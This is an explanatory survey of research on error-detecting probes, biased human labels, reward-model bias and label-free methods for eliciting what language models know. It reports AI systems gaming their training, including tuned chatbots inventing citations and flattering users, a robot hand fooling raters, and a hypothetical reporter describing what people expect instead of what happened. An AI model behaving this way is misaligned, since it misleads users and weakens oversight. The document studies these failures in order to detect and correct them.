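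The clearest gain from these probes so far is reduced computation. Zhang and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe gave an intermediate answer a probability above 0.85 of being right, which saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), stopping early saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU while keeping 97% of the original performance, and the probe also worked on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. That probe estimates which option the model has settled on, so it would also stop the reasoning early when the model had settled firmly on a wrong one.

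In *Hidden Error Awareness*, retrying improved accuracy little or not at all. Asking Qwen2.5-3B to revise every answer lowered its accuracy from 60% to 57%, and using the probe to choose between the original and the revision returned it to 60%. Using the probe to choose among twelve attempts gave 62%, compared with 75% for choosing the most common answer. Even when the researchers requested revisions only for answers they knew to be wrong, accuracy rose by just one point. A perfect detector would therefore have barely helped, because the model could rarely correct its errors. By contrast, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* found large gains from using a probe to choose among Mistral's answers to mathematics problems, though that probe had thousands of training examples, compared with 100 here.

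*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* helps explain why one remedy won't suit every failure. The researchers took wrong solutions from two Qwen3 models and generated fresh continuations from many points in each one. Let V_t be the chance that a continuation from step t reaches the right answer. The best chance remaining from step t onwards is

V*_t = max V_s over all steps s ≥ t

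If V* is at or below 0.1 before the reasoning starts, the problem is beyond the model. This was the most common case. If V* stays above 0.1 to the end, another attempt could well succeed. Otherwise, the solution became unrecoverable at the first step where V* fell to 0.1 or below, and the best remedy would be to go back to just before that step.

A probe trained on final answers did not separate these cases well. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it detected wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a classifier that used text features such as sentence length and signs of backtracking. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 47% of the failures that another attempt could have fixed and 81% of those that became unrecoverable partway through.

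Finding the step where a solution failed was harder still. No single probe did better than a rule that ignored the hidden states and always guessed the same fraction of the way through the solution. That rule is hard to beat because these failures typically come 70 to 75% of the way through. The test labels were also noisy, since each V_t was estimated from only 4 to 16 continuations. A search that used continuations instead of a probe came within two steps of the labelled position 80% of the time, but it used the same continuations that had produced the labels.

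### Errors in tool use

A wrong tool call can do damage before anyone reads the model's answer. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, gave 750 tool requests to each of 18 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. A checking program sorted the faulty calls into six kinds, including invented tools, missing arguments and arguments of the wrong data type. Ordinary software can catch some of these, but it is much less likely to catch a plausible but wrong value, such as the wrong date for a booking.

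A linear probe at the last token of the call scored above 0.80 at most layers in most of the models, and about 0.06 higher in 70-billion-parameter models than in those with about 8 billion. The team also trained probes on some kinds of error, such as wrong values and missing arguments, and tested them on others, such as wrong data types and invented tools. Many still scored above 0.75, and scores were again higher in the larger models. This suggests that the probes had learned something common to different kinds of faulty call.

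The test covered new kinds of error but not new material, because all the requests came from one benchmark. It was also small, since Yeats and colleagues kept only models that got more than 80% of calls right, which left fewer than 150 faulty calls per model to divide between training and testing. And in the 70-billion-parameter models, a simple measure of how improbable a call was under the model scored an average of 0.80 without any training.

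Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, tested a harder kind of transfer, from ordinary runs to adversarial ones, in which someone tries to make the model misbehave. They trained probes on ordinary runs of three models that used tools for office work, banking, travel and messaging. On ordinary runs of tasks not used in training, the probes scored 0.62 to 0.70. Under adversarial conditions, most scores stayed close to that range, but one fell below chance. Token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, did better than the probe in every case, but the difference was statistically clear only where the probe scored below chance.

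The probe was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it used the hidden state just before the model wrote the call, while the entropy came from the tokens of the call itself. It also used only the last layer, and Yeats and colleagues got their best results from middle to late layers. A probe that used the call's tokens and an earlier layer might close the gap on ordinary runs. But this probe was trained only on ordinary runs, and its scores on them gave no indication that it would fail in the adversarial case.

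### Separate signals or surface features

Failed transfer could mean that models have a separate error signal for each skill, or that probes learn surface features of their training data. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, give a clear example of the second possibility using RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied material for three tasks. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers when turning structured data into prose, 52% when answering questions and 46% when writing summaries.

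A rule that flagged every structured-data answer and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71. Published detectors that use the model's internals scored 0.70 to 0.75. A linear probe reached 0.80 on the whole collection but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task, so part of its score probably came from distinguishing between tasks. On SQuAD, a different dataset, the probe scored 0.51, and the other detectors did little better.

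A probe can also learn a surface feature from training data that looks clean. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were nearly perfect on the plain sentences but had an AUROC near 0 on the negated ones, which means they almost always scored false sentences above true ones. They had presumably learned to detect whether the city and the country belong together. Probes trained on the same sentences in the middle layers handled both kinds well, so the model did have a more general signal, but only at some layers.

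*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for separate signals. Its probes transferred among three datasets of factual recall but not to biology or mathematics, much like the skill-specific pattern in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. Training a probe on six tasks did not make it work on a seventh. A weighted sum of the six tasks' individual probes also failed on the seventh, even when the researchers used marked answers from that task to choose the weights.

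Azizian and colleagues also point to the nearly perpendicular directions of their probes, but this is weak evidence. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared probes a and b with a different measure:

cos_Σ(a, b) = a·Σb / √((a·Σa)(b·Σb))

Here Σ is the covariance of the test data's hidden states, a table of how their values vary together. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The 98% is unsurprising, because two probes whose scores are highly correlated on a test set will do about equally well on it, but it confirms that the ordinary cosine is a poor predictor of transfer.

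Ying and colleagues argue that general and specific signals coexist. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored only about 0.55 when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all these kinds of data together worked on all of them, which the researchers take as proof of a general direction. But a single probe can also do this by adding up several separate signals. Azizian and colleagues found that summing the weights of separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the tasks.

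An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the surface features of the questions independently of the skill they require. Researchers would train a probe on trivia, then test it on trivia with different wording, negations, answer formats and error rates, and on arithmetic that matches the original trivia in format, length and error rate. If models have a separate error signal for each skill, the probe should keep working on the altered trivia and fail on the matched arithmetic. If the probe learned surface features instead, it should fail on the altered trivia, and balancing those features in the training data should improve transfer.

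No study here includes the full experiment, but some include parts of it. Phi-4-mini's detector still worked when the text changed from English to Arabic, which changes nearly every surface feature, so it can't have depended on wording alone. The RAGTruth and negation results show that other probes do depend on surface features. Azizian and colleagues' detector failed on a task left out of its training, which suggests that different tasks have separate error signals, although six training tasks may be too few to reveal a shared one. Poulis and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer.

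How much marking a detector requires depends on why it fails on new tasks. If it fails mainly because it learned surface features of its training tasks, a large and varied set of marked answers could produce a detector that works on tasks nobody has marked. If each skill has its own error signal, developers will need marked answers for every new skill, and any bias in those marks can enter the detector each time.

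## Why biased labels are hard to correct

Extra raters cancel random mistakes but not shared ones, and this affects which errors remain in a large collection of labels. Suppose five raters judge whether a claim is true, and each is independently wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong when at least three of them are:

P(majority wrong) = 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

A majority vote of five raters is wrong only when at least three of them are wrong about the same item. If each rater errs 20% of the time, independently of the others, the vote cuts the error rate to 5.8%.

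If most people hold a false belief about one kind of claim, so that each rater is wrong about it 60% of the time, the same calculation gives a 0.68 probability that the majority is wrong. The table shows the majority's error rate for panels of different sizes if one claim in ten is of this kind.

| Raters | Ordinary claims | Misunderstood claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 24% |
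| 5 | 5.8% | 68% | 12% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 85% | 8.5% |
| 101 | almost 0% | 98% | 9.8% |

A company that looked only at the last column would think the first 24 extra raters were worth paying for. With that many raters, nearly all the remaining errors are about the misunderstood claims. Adding more raters makes the total rise again towards 10%, because the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong about every misunderstood claim.

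Disagreement among raters can help identify some wrong labels. If each rater has a 60% chance of being wrong, five raters are unanimous only 9% of the time, so a developer could send the split votes to an expert. But if 95% of people hold a false belief, all five raters are wrong together 77% of the time, and their unanimous labels look like the most reliable in the collection.

### How rater bias becomes model output

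To tune a chatbot, developers often show raters two answers and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, which learns to predict the raters' choices by giving each answer a score r. The standard formula is:

P(raters prefer A to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Suppose raters have no time to check citations, and choose the answer with detailed citations 70% of the time when two answers are otherwise alike. To match their choices, the reward model has to score that answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. Collecting more of these comparisons makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

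The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the best solution to this standard objective:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model adds invented citations to 5% of its answers and β is 0.2, the odds of an invented citation rise by a factor of exp(0.847/0.2), or about 69. The tuned model then invents citations in 78% of its answers, or in 99.6% if β is 0.1. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but the calculation shows how a moderate preference among raters can lead a model to do something almost every time.

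If raters share a false belief and prefer answers that repeat it, tuning on their ratings rewards the model for repeating it, even if the model learned the truth from expert papers during pretraining and its hidden states still contain the correct answer.

### Whether models learn their raters' mistakes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects advanced systems to cause human extinction, lists this problem as item 20 among his reasons. He describes raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable". The best prediction of what raters will say therefore includes their errors, and a model that learns from their feedback learns the errors too. He concludes that a system that perfectly maximised the rewards its raters give would kill them, but one can accept his premise about errors without accepting that conclusion.

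*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is a fictional dialogue on the forum LessWrong between an optimist and a pessimist whose views resemble Yudkowsky's. The optimist points out that neural networks can learn from extremely noisy labels, and asks why biased human ratings would do more than slightly reduce performance.

Her evidence is an experiment on image classifiers by Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), reported in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and added 100 randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled image. About ten of those labels were right by chance, so the correct digit had about 11 of the 101 labels and each wrong digit had about ten. Their best network still identified 91% of the test digits, because the random labels mostly cancelled out during training and left a weak but consistent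 signal towards the right answer.

To tolerate more random labels, the network needed more reliable ones. It needed about 2,000 reliable labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten random labels for each reliable one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

There is also a theoretical limit on how much noise a network can tolerate. Suppose a share q of labels is wrong and the errors fall evenly over the other K − 1 classes. The correct class is still the most common label as long as

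1 − q > q / (K − 1), which means q < (K − 1) / K

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if the share of wrong labels is below a certain limit, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grows, with no special treatment of the noise. The limit is 90% for classifying ten digits and 50% for a true-or-false question. Raters who are wrong about a true-or-false claim 60% of the time are above the limit.

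Rolnick's team also tested uneven noise, which is closer to bias. They used 20 noisy labels for each reliable one and made some wrong digits more common than others, such as those that networks most often confuse with the correct digit. Accuracy stayed close to its level under even noise until the most common wrong digit appeared almost as often as the right one. The team never tested a case where a wrong digit was the most common label.

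In the comments on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, one reader cited this result against item 20. John Wentworth (johnswentworth), who had taken over the pessimist's side, replied that it supports item 20. He read the graph as showing that accuracy dropped from nearly 90% to about 50% when the wrong digit became as common as the right one. He expects accuracy to fall almost to zero once the wrong digit is more common, because the network will learn the most common label.

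The other commenter answered that mislabelling a large minority of cases is also a regular, easily described error. If models readily learn such errors, accuracy should fall long before the wrong label becomes more common than the correct one, but it hardly fell. Wentworth attributes this to the experiment scoring only each network's top guess. If 20% of the 1s are labelled 7, a network should learn to give 7 a probability of about 20%, and its top guess will still be 1. Someone noted in reply that some of the accuracy curves fall faster than this explanation predicts, perhaps because noise also slows learning.

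Chatbots usually sample their words instead of always choosing the most probable one, so even an error in a minority of labels can reach users. If 20% of the labels state a falsehood, a model that learned to imitate them would repeat it in roughly one answer in five. A classifier's accuracy would not show this error, because it counts only the most probable label.

The experiment is also limited because the wrong label could depend on the digit but not on the particular image, whereas people's mistakes often depend on details of the case. A variation on another commenter's example shows why this matters. Deck A should contain only cards marked 0, and deck B only cards marked 1, but someone has swapped a third of the cards. If the swaps are random, the best prediction for deck A is always 0, which is right for every card in the original deck. If exactly every third card is swapped, a model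 that learns the pattern will predict 1 for those cards and be wrong about a third of the original deck.

Both decks have the same share of wrong labels, and most labels in each are correct. But a model can ignore the errors only if the correct label is the most common one within every kind of case the model can tell apart. This is a much stricter condition than a correct majority overall, and more capable models can tell more kinds of case apart.

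The commenter who had cited Rolnick's team later narrowed the claim, saying only that the results show item 20 is not an obviously fatal problem, and agreed that labelling mistakes will make some things go wrong. The two sides end up fairly close on the narrower issue of whether consistent errors produce unreliable answers.

### Predicting the labeller or modelling the thing

A 2015 essay by Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, describes two ways a model can fit human labels. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* draws on his example of a system that labels videos. The system could predict which label a person would choose, or it could work out what the video shows, in roughly the way a person's brain does. The two methods usually give the same label. But if a video consists of the text "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple", a person might accept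 the offer, so a system that predicts people's choices could label the video an apple, while one that works out what the video shows would not.

Most labels are right, so ordinary training examples hardly distinguish a system that answers correctly from one that predicts the labeller. The two differ when the labeller is wrong, and training then rewards the system that predicts the labeller. Consistent mistakes add to this pressure, and a larger set of labels contains more of them. Random mistakes add little because they can't be predicted.

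Which system training produces also depends on how easily a network can learn each one. Christiano suggested that a search for the shortest program would tend to find one that predicts the labeller, while a search for a small circuit would tend to find one that models the video directly. The dialogue therefore treats this as an empirical question that depends on the details of training. Wentworth, arguing as the pessimist, answers that "this text is a bribe" is not a hard idea to learn, since people understand it at once.

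He also cites a 2017 case in which people rated short videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it only appeared to be holding the ball.

The optimist replies that the robot hand learned everything from ratings, while a language model learns most of what it can do from text and changes only slightly during tuning. The penalty in the objective above limits that change, but it is large only for outputs that the starting model would almost never produce. Invented citations and popular falsehoods are already common in the starting model's output, so the penalty offers little protection against them.

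### Students with weak teachers

It is hard to measure how much a model copies people's mistakes, because the test needs correct answers to questions that people get wrong. In 2023, a team at OpenAI avoided this problem by using a weak model in place of people. They trained the weak model on correct labels and had it label new questions, many of which it got wrong. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels and compared its answers with the correct ones.

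Their measure was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that has worked on the same problem, gives the formula as:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score of a second copy of the strong model, trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that perfectly imitated its teacher, including its mistakes, would have a PGR of 0.

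OpenAI tested models from the GPT-4 family on language tasks, chess puzzles and the prediction of human preferences. The strong students consistently did better than their weak teachers, so they were not simply copying the teachers' labels, but they generally did worse than strong models trained on ground-truth labels.

A LessWrong post on *weak to strong generalization* offers an explanation for why a network may not copy its teacher's mistakes. A network tends to treat similar questions alike, so to reproduce a mistake, it would have to make the same mistake on similar questions that the teacher got right. Training on the correct labels for those questions discourages this. The explanation works for scattered errors, but when a teacher is wrong about a whole class of similar questions, there are no correct labels within that class to counteract the mistake.

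Wentworth made a rough estimate of how much one of OpenAI's students had copied. He read the following figures off the graphs for a language task:

- The teacher was right on 60% of the questions, and the student agreed with it on 90% of those. The student was therefore wrong on 10% of 60%, or 6% of all questions, through its own mistakes.
- The teacher was wrong on the other 40%, and the student agreed with it on about 70% of those. That makes another 28% of all questions on which the student was wrong.

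The student was wrong 34% of the time, and Wentworth attributed 28 of those 34 percentage points to copying. He concluded that copying was already the main obstacle to better performance, although he said elsewhere that he had not done the analysis very carefully.

Another commenter objected that this assumes the student would have correctly answered all the questions the teacher got wrong if it had not learned from the teacher. Some questions are hard for both models. If the student would have missed 40% of the questions the teacher got wrong even after training on correct labels, then 16 of the 28 points would have occurred anyway, and copying would account for only 12. The true figure can't be determined from the graph Wentworth used, because it does not show how the student would have done with correct labels. The graph does show that a teacher and student of about equal size give very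 similar answers, and this similarity must come mostly from shared limitations.

The larger the student was relative to its teacher, the less often it repeated the teacher's mistakes. This is good evidence that more capable models don't always copy errors more faithfully. But the same commenter thought the best reason for doubt was in an appendix to OpenAI's paper, where the strong model copied a great deal when the weak model's errors were easy to predict. Item 20 is about errors of this kind. A small model's mistakes may be a poor substitute for human misconceptions, which are often simple to state.

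Anthropic was still using this design in 2026, with two small Qwen models as teacher and student. One comparison method trained the student only on labels the teacher was confident about. This filter removes mistakes that come from uncertainty, but it can't remove misconceptions the teacher is confident in, like the one the five unanimous raters shared.

### Removing a bias from a reward model

Developers can also leave the labels as they are and correct the reward model trained on them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried to do this with the reward model's own hidden states. To find the direction for hedging, they took answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and the same answers without those words. The mean difference between the two groups' hidden states, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p, which they removed from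 each hidden state before the reward model computed its score:

h_new = h − α (p·h) p

With α = 1, this removes everything that lies along p. The method, called projection, needs few labelled examples and no retraining.

All five reward models tested, including some of the best open ones, gave higher scores to wrong answers stated directly than to the same wrong answers with a hedge. When the correct answer contained a hedge, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. A chatbot tuned with such a reward model would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right. Projection reduced this bias in every model, and afterwards the reward models scored hedged answers higher mainly on questions the reward models got wrong.

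Projection can also remove useful information. In one reward model, projection raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 between the confidence level the model scored highest and whether the answer was correct. In another, whose scores already reflected correctness better, full projection lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. The second model's confidence direction evidently carried some information about correctness, which setting α to 0.5 preserved.

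Length bias was also fairly easy to correct. In the tests, an older reward model was biased towards long answers. The developers of several newer models had chosen training data to eliminate that bias but had overcorrected, so these models were biased towards short answers and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Projection reduced both biases. Combining the corrections for length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list lowered average accuracy on a general test only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

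Projection did not work for sycophancy, which here means favouring answers that agree with the user. Fein's team selected questions that each reward model got right on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to favour the user's answer when it was right. Users are often right, so agreement is partly a sign of quality, and no single direction separated useful agreement from harmful agreement. The reward models also scored text higher or lower depending on which language model's style it resembled, and the researchers class this bias as resistant to projection too.

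A correction can remove the bias it targets and still cause another problem. Lamparth and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using a reward model that deducted points for length. The table compares training with no length penalty to training with the strongest penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answer, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
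| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence for correct answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate, and its stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. A length penalty discourages hedging, which takes up words, and reward models already favour answers that sound confident. The researchers call this reward bias substitution. The model's accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU did not change, so a developer who tested only that would have missed these problems.

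Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the change, but it is less certain how. Stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, and accuracy may have fallen partly because the model had less room to work out an answer.

Developers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of answers with the corrected reward model. Lamparth's team prove that no score computed this way can distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers the quality of answers, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set. Tuning makes a model produce different answers from those in the set, and which ones it produces depends on the starting model. To check a correction reliably, developers therefore have to tune a model with the corrected reward model, or use it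 to select among sampled answers, and then measure quality along with other features such as confidence and sycophancy. None of 30 published works on reducing such biases reported all of this evidence.

One published correction for length bias reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 on a set of open-ended prompts. But that figure pools answers to different prompts, whereas tuning compares answers to the same prompt. On that comparison, three of the four newest reward models had a stronger correlation with length after the correction than before, and they now favoured short answers.

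All these corrections require someone to identify the bias first. This is easy for hedging, because anyone can add "I'm not entirely sure" to an answer without knowing whether the answer is true. To find a direction for a false belief that the raters share, researchers would need correctly sorted examples of true and false claims on that subject, but their raters would sort them wrongly. Training an error detector on the same raters' labels presents the same difficulty.

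## Whether a detector can escape the bias of its own labels

The capital of Australia is Canberra, but many people think it is Sydney. Suppose a company asks people who all share this mistaken belief to mark a chatbot's answers right or wrong, then trains an error probe on their marks. They will mark "Sydney" right and "Canberra" wrong, and the probe may learn to do the same. The circularity objection is that the probe is supposed to catch errors that biased labels helped to cause, but it learns what counts as an error from labels with the same bias.

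Even a few biased labels can lead training to favour a probe that tracks popular belief over one that tracks truth. Suppose the markers are wrong about 1% of the answers, all of them involving popular falsehoods. A probe that always assigns a probability of 0.95 to the true verdict has a log loss of 0.051 where the markers are right and 3.00 where they are wrong, which averages 0.081. A probe that tracks popular belief with the same confidence has a loss of 0.051 on every answer. Training will favour the second probe if popular belief is as easy to read from the hidden states as truth is. If it is harder to read, the penalty on large weights may keep the probe tracking truth, because the larger weights needed to fit the wrong labels would increase the penalty by more than they reduce the log loss.

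A held-out test will not reveal the problem if the same people labeled the test answers, because the probe for popular belief scores higher on their labels than the probe for truth. A developer who uses that test to choose a layer may therefore choose the one that best reproduces the labelers' beliefs.

Christiano's research group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described a more general version of this problem in 2021, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI guards a diamond in a vault that people can check only through cameras. They want to train a "reporter" to answer questions about what the AI's internal model of the world contains, but they can mark its answers only in situations they understand. A direct translator would report what the internal model represents, while a human simulator would report what a person watching the cameras would conclude. Both would get full marks in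 those situations. Their answers differ when a thief steals the diamond and hacks the camera to show it still in place. The human simulator would still say the diamond is there, because the footage is the same. Extra cameras might help, but ARC does not want to depend on them, since a sophisticated enough system might defeat them all.

In ARC's problem, the training labels can all be correct, in which case the direct translator and the human simulator fit them equally well. If the labels are biased, the human simulator fits them better.

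### Searching for truth without labels

One way to avoid biased labels is to use no labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS). They took yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and ran each through a model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", so that one text was true and the other false. They saved a hidden state for each text, then subtracted the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and did the same for the "No" states, so that a probe could not simply detect the last word.

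They then trained a linear probe to give each text a probability p of being true, by minimising this loss over all the questions:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second term, the confidence loss, is lower when one of the two probabilities is near zero.

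Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.2 for the question about cats. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 would give 0.25, and two of 0.9 would give 1.45. But swapping the original probabilities, so that "Yes" gets 0.2 and "No" gets 0.9, also gives 0.05. The loss can therefore separate true statements from false ones but not show which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues scored both readings of each probe and kept the more accurate one. This uses correct answers, but only to choose between the two readings.

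Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with the threshold set so that each of the two answers came up half the time, gave 67.2%. Most of that four-point gain came from one model, T5, which improved by nearly 13 points, while RoBERTa did about two points worse. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS missed much of the information about correct answers in the hidden states.

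In a test more relevant to bias, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with several wrongly answered questions to encourage more wrong answers. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. In that model, at least, the misleading text made the answers less accurate without reducing what a label-free probe could read.

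### Other features that fit the same loss

The method relies on the idea that few features other than truth are consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss does not favour truth. For example, a feature h could be 1 for questions with an even number of words and 0 for the others. If a probe gives p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h, both terms of the loss are zero, because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. The same is true of any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others. The proof does not establish that a linear probe can express every such feature, or that training will find it. Which feature training finds depends on which is most prominent in the hidden states.

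To test this, they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts that asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether a film review was positive. CCS then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. They trained it 50 times from different random starting points, and in many runs it sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. Two simpler label-free methods also detected the added word. A probe trained on correct labels still classified the reviews well.

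In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The label-free probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer. In another version, Alice gave no opinion on the text being classified, but earlier examples showed her answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answers about companies.

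Burns suggested that only a few features would resemble truth in this way, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues reply that there may be many, because it is useful for a model trained on internet text to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. I think this is the decisive problem for biased labels too.

Anyone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia also denies that Canberra is, so popular belief is as consistent under negation as truth. A probe trained without labels could therefore learn the same falsehood that biased labelers would have taught it.

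### Training on cases that people can check

People who are wrong about some subjects are right about many others, so a developer could train a probe only on answers that people can reliably check, and hope that it also works where they can't. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models to test whether a detector can escape the bias of its labels. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions. Training rewarded the correct answer if the prompt contained the name "Alice", and an answer that followed a false rule if it contained "Bob". Bob's mistakes are therefore systematic, like label bias. In addition problems, for example, his rule accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so 12 + 34 = 56 counts as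 true and 12 + 34 = 46 as false.

In their hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, then used it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured how much of the gap between a poor probe and a good one this probe closed, as in research on weak-to-strong generalisation. The poor probe, trained on Bob's false labels, had an average AUROC of 0.53 for predicting the truth. The good one, trained and tested on Alice's prompts with correct labels, had 0.87.

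| What the probe was trained on | Gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| Bob's prompts, with Bob's false labels | 0% |
| All prompts, without labels (CCS) | 15% |
| Alice's easy questions, without labels (CCS) | 54% |
| Alice's easy questions, with correct labels (best method) | 75% |
| Bob's prompts, with correct labels | 98% |

The first and last rows are the most direct evidence for the circularity objection. Both probes used the final layer's hidden states on Bob's prompts, but the probe trained on correct labels had an AUROC of 0.86, while the one trained on Bob's labels performed close to chance. The hidden states still contained the truth, but the biased labels trained the probe to detect something else. This is an extreme case because Bob's labels follow a false rule throughout. If only 1% of the labels marked popular falsehoods as true, they would do far less damage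 overall, though they might do as much on those particular claims.

The 75% is encouraging, since that probe never had a label for any of Bob's prompts or for any hard question. When the questions did not also get harder, the best method recovered 89%. Probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, some of them followed the model's output, including Bob's mistakes. To choose a layer without using Bob's answers, Mallen and colleagues took the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as the best probe did.

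Label-free probes did worse when they had all the prompts to learn from, even though their main advantage is that they can use unlabelled data. They were also sensitive to prompt wording. On Mistral 7B, varying the wording cut the share recovered by CCS, a label-free probe, from 67% to about zero, while the best labelled method went from 87% to 83%.

The team also tried to detect Bob's prompts without judging any answer. They recorded the probe scores at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the pattern of scores was on a new question. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. Such a detector needs no examples of bad behaviour, but it works only if the model processes the question differently when it is going to be wrong.

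That may not happen with a real misconception. Each quirky model had learned the correct answers in Alice's prompts, so a probe could find them. A model that has learned a falsehood from nearly all its data has no equivalent of Alice's prompts, and may treat the falsehood as correct. One of the 12 datasets comes close to the Sydney case, since Bob's rule there is that a region's largest city is its capital. But it provides little evidence, because the models hardly learned the rule. The poor probe scored 0.89 and the good one 0.93, a gap too small to measure reliably.

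Choosing the easy cases is also difficult in practice, because markers can all be confident of the same falsehood. The selection therefore has to be based on something outside their beliefs, such as an official record or a calculation.

### Letting the model find a coherent labelling

Anthropic has tested a third approach, in which a pretrained model labels the data itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their method internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It searches for a set of labels D in which the model can predict each label from all the others. This property is called mutual predictability:

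P(D) = Σ_i ln p(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled examples)

Here x_i is an example, such as a question with a proposed answer, and y_i is its label, "True" or "False". If the model assigns each of three labels a probability of 0.9 given the other two, P(D) is 3 × ln 0.9 = −0.32. If the labels follow no pattern the model recognises and each gets 0.5, P(D) is −2.08.

This score has a degenerate solution. If every label is "True", the model can predict the next "True" almost perfectly, and with probabilities of 0.99 the score rises to −0.03. The full score therefore subtracts the number of contradictions I(D), such as two different answers to one sum that are both labelled true:

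U(D) = α P(D) − I(D)

The constant α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. It isn't feasible to try every possible set of labels, so the program starts with about eight random ones and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an example, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the current labels.
2. Repair any contradictions this creates, changing older labels if that gives a better score.
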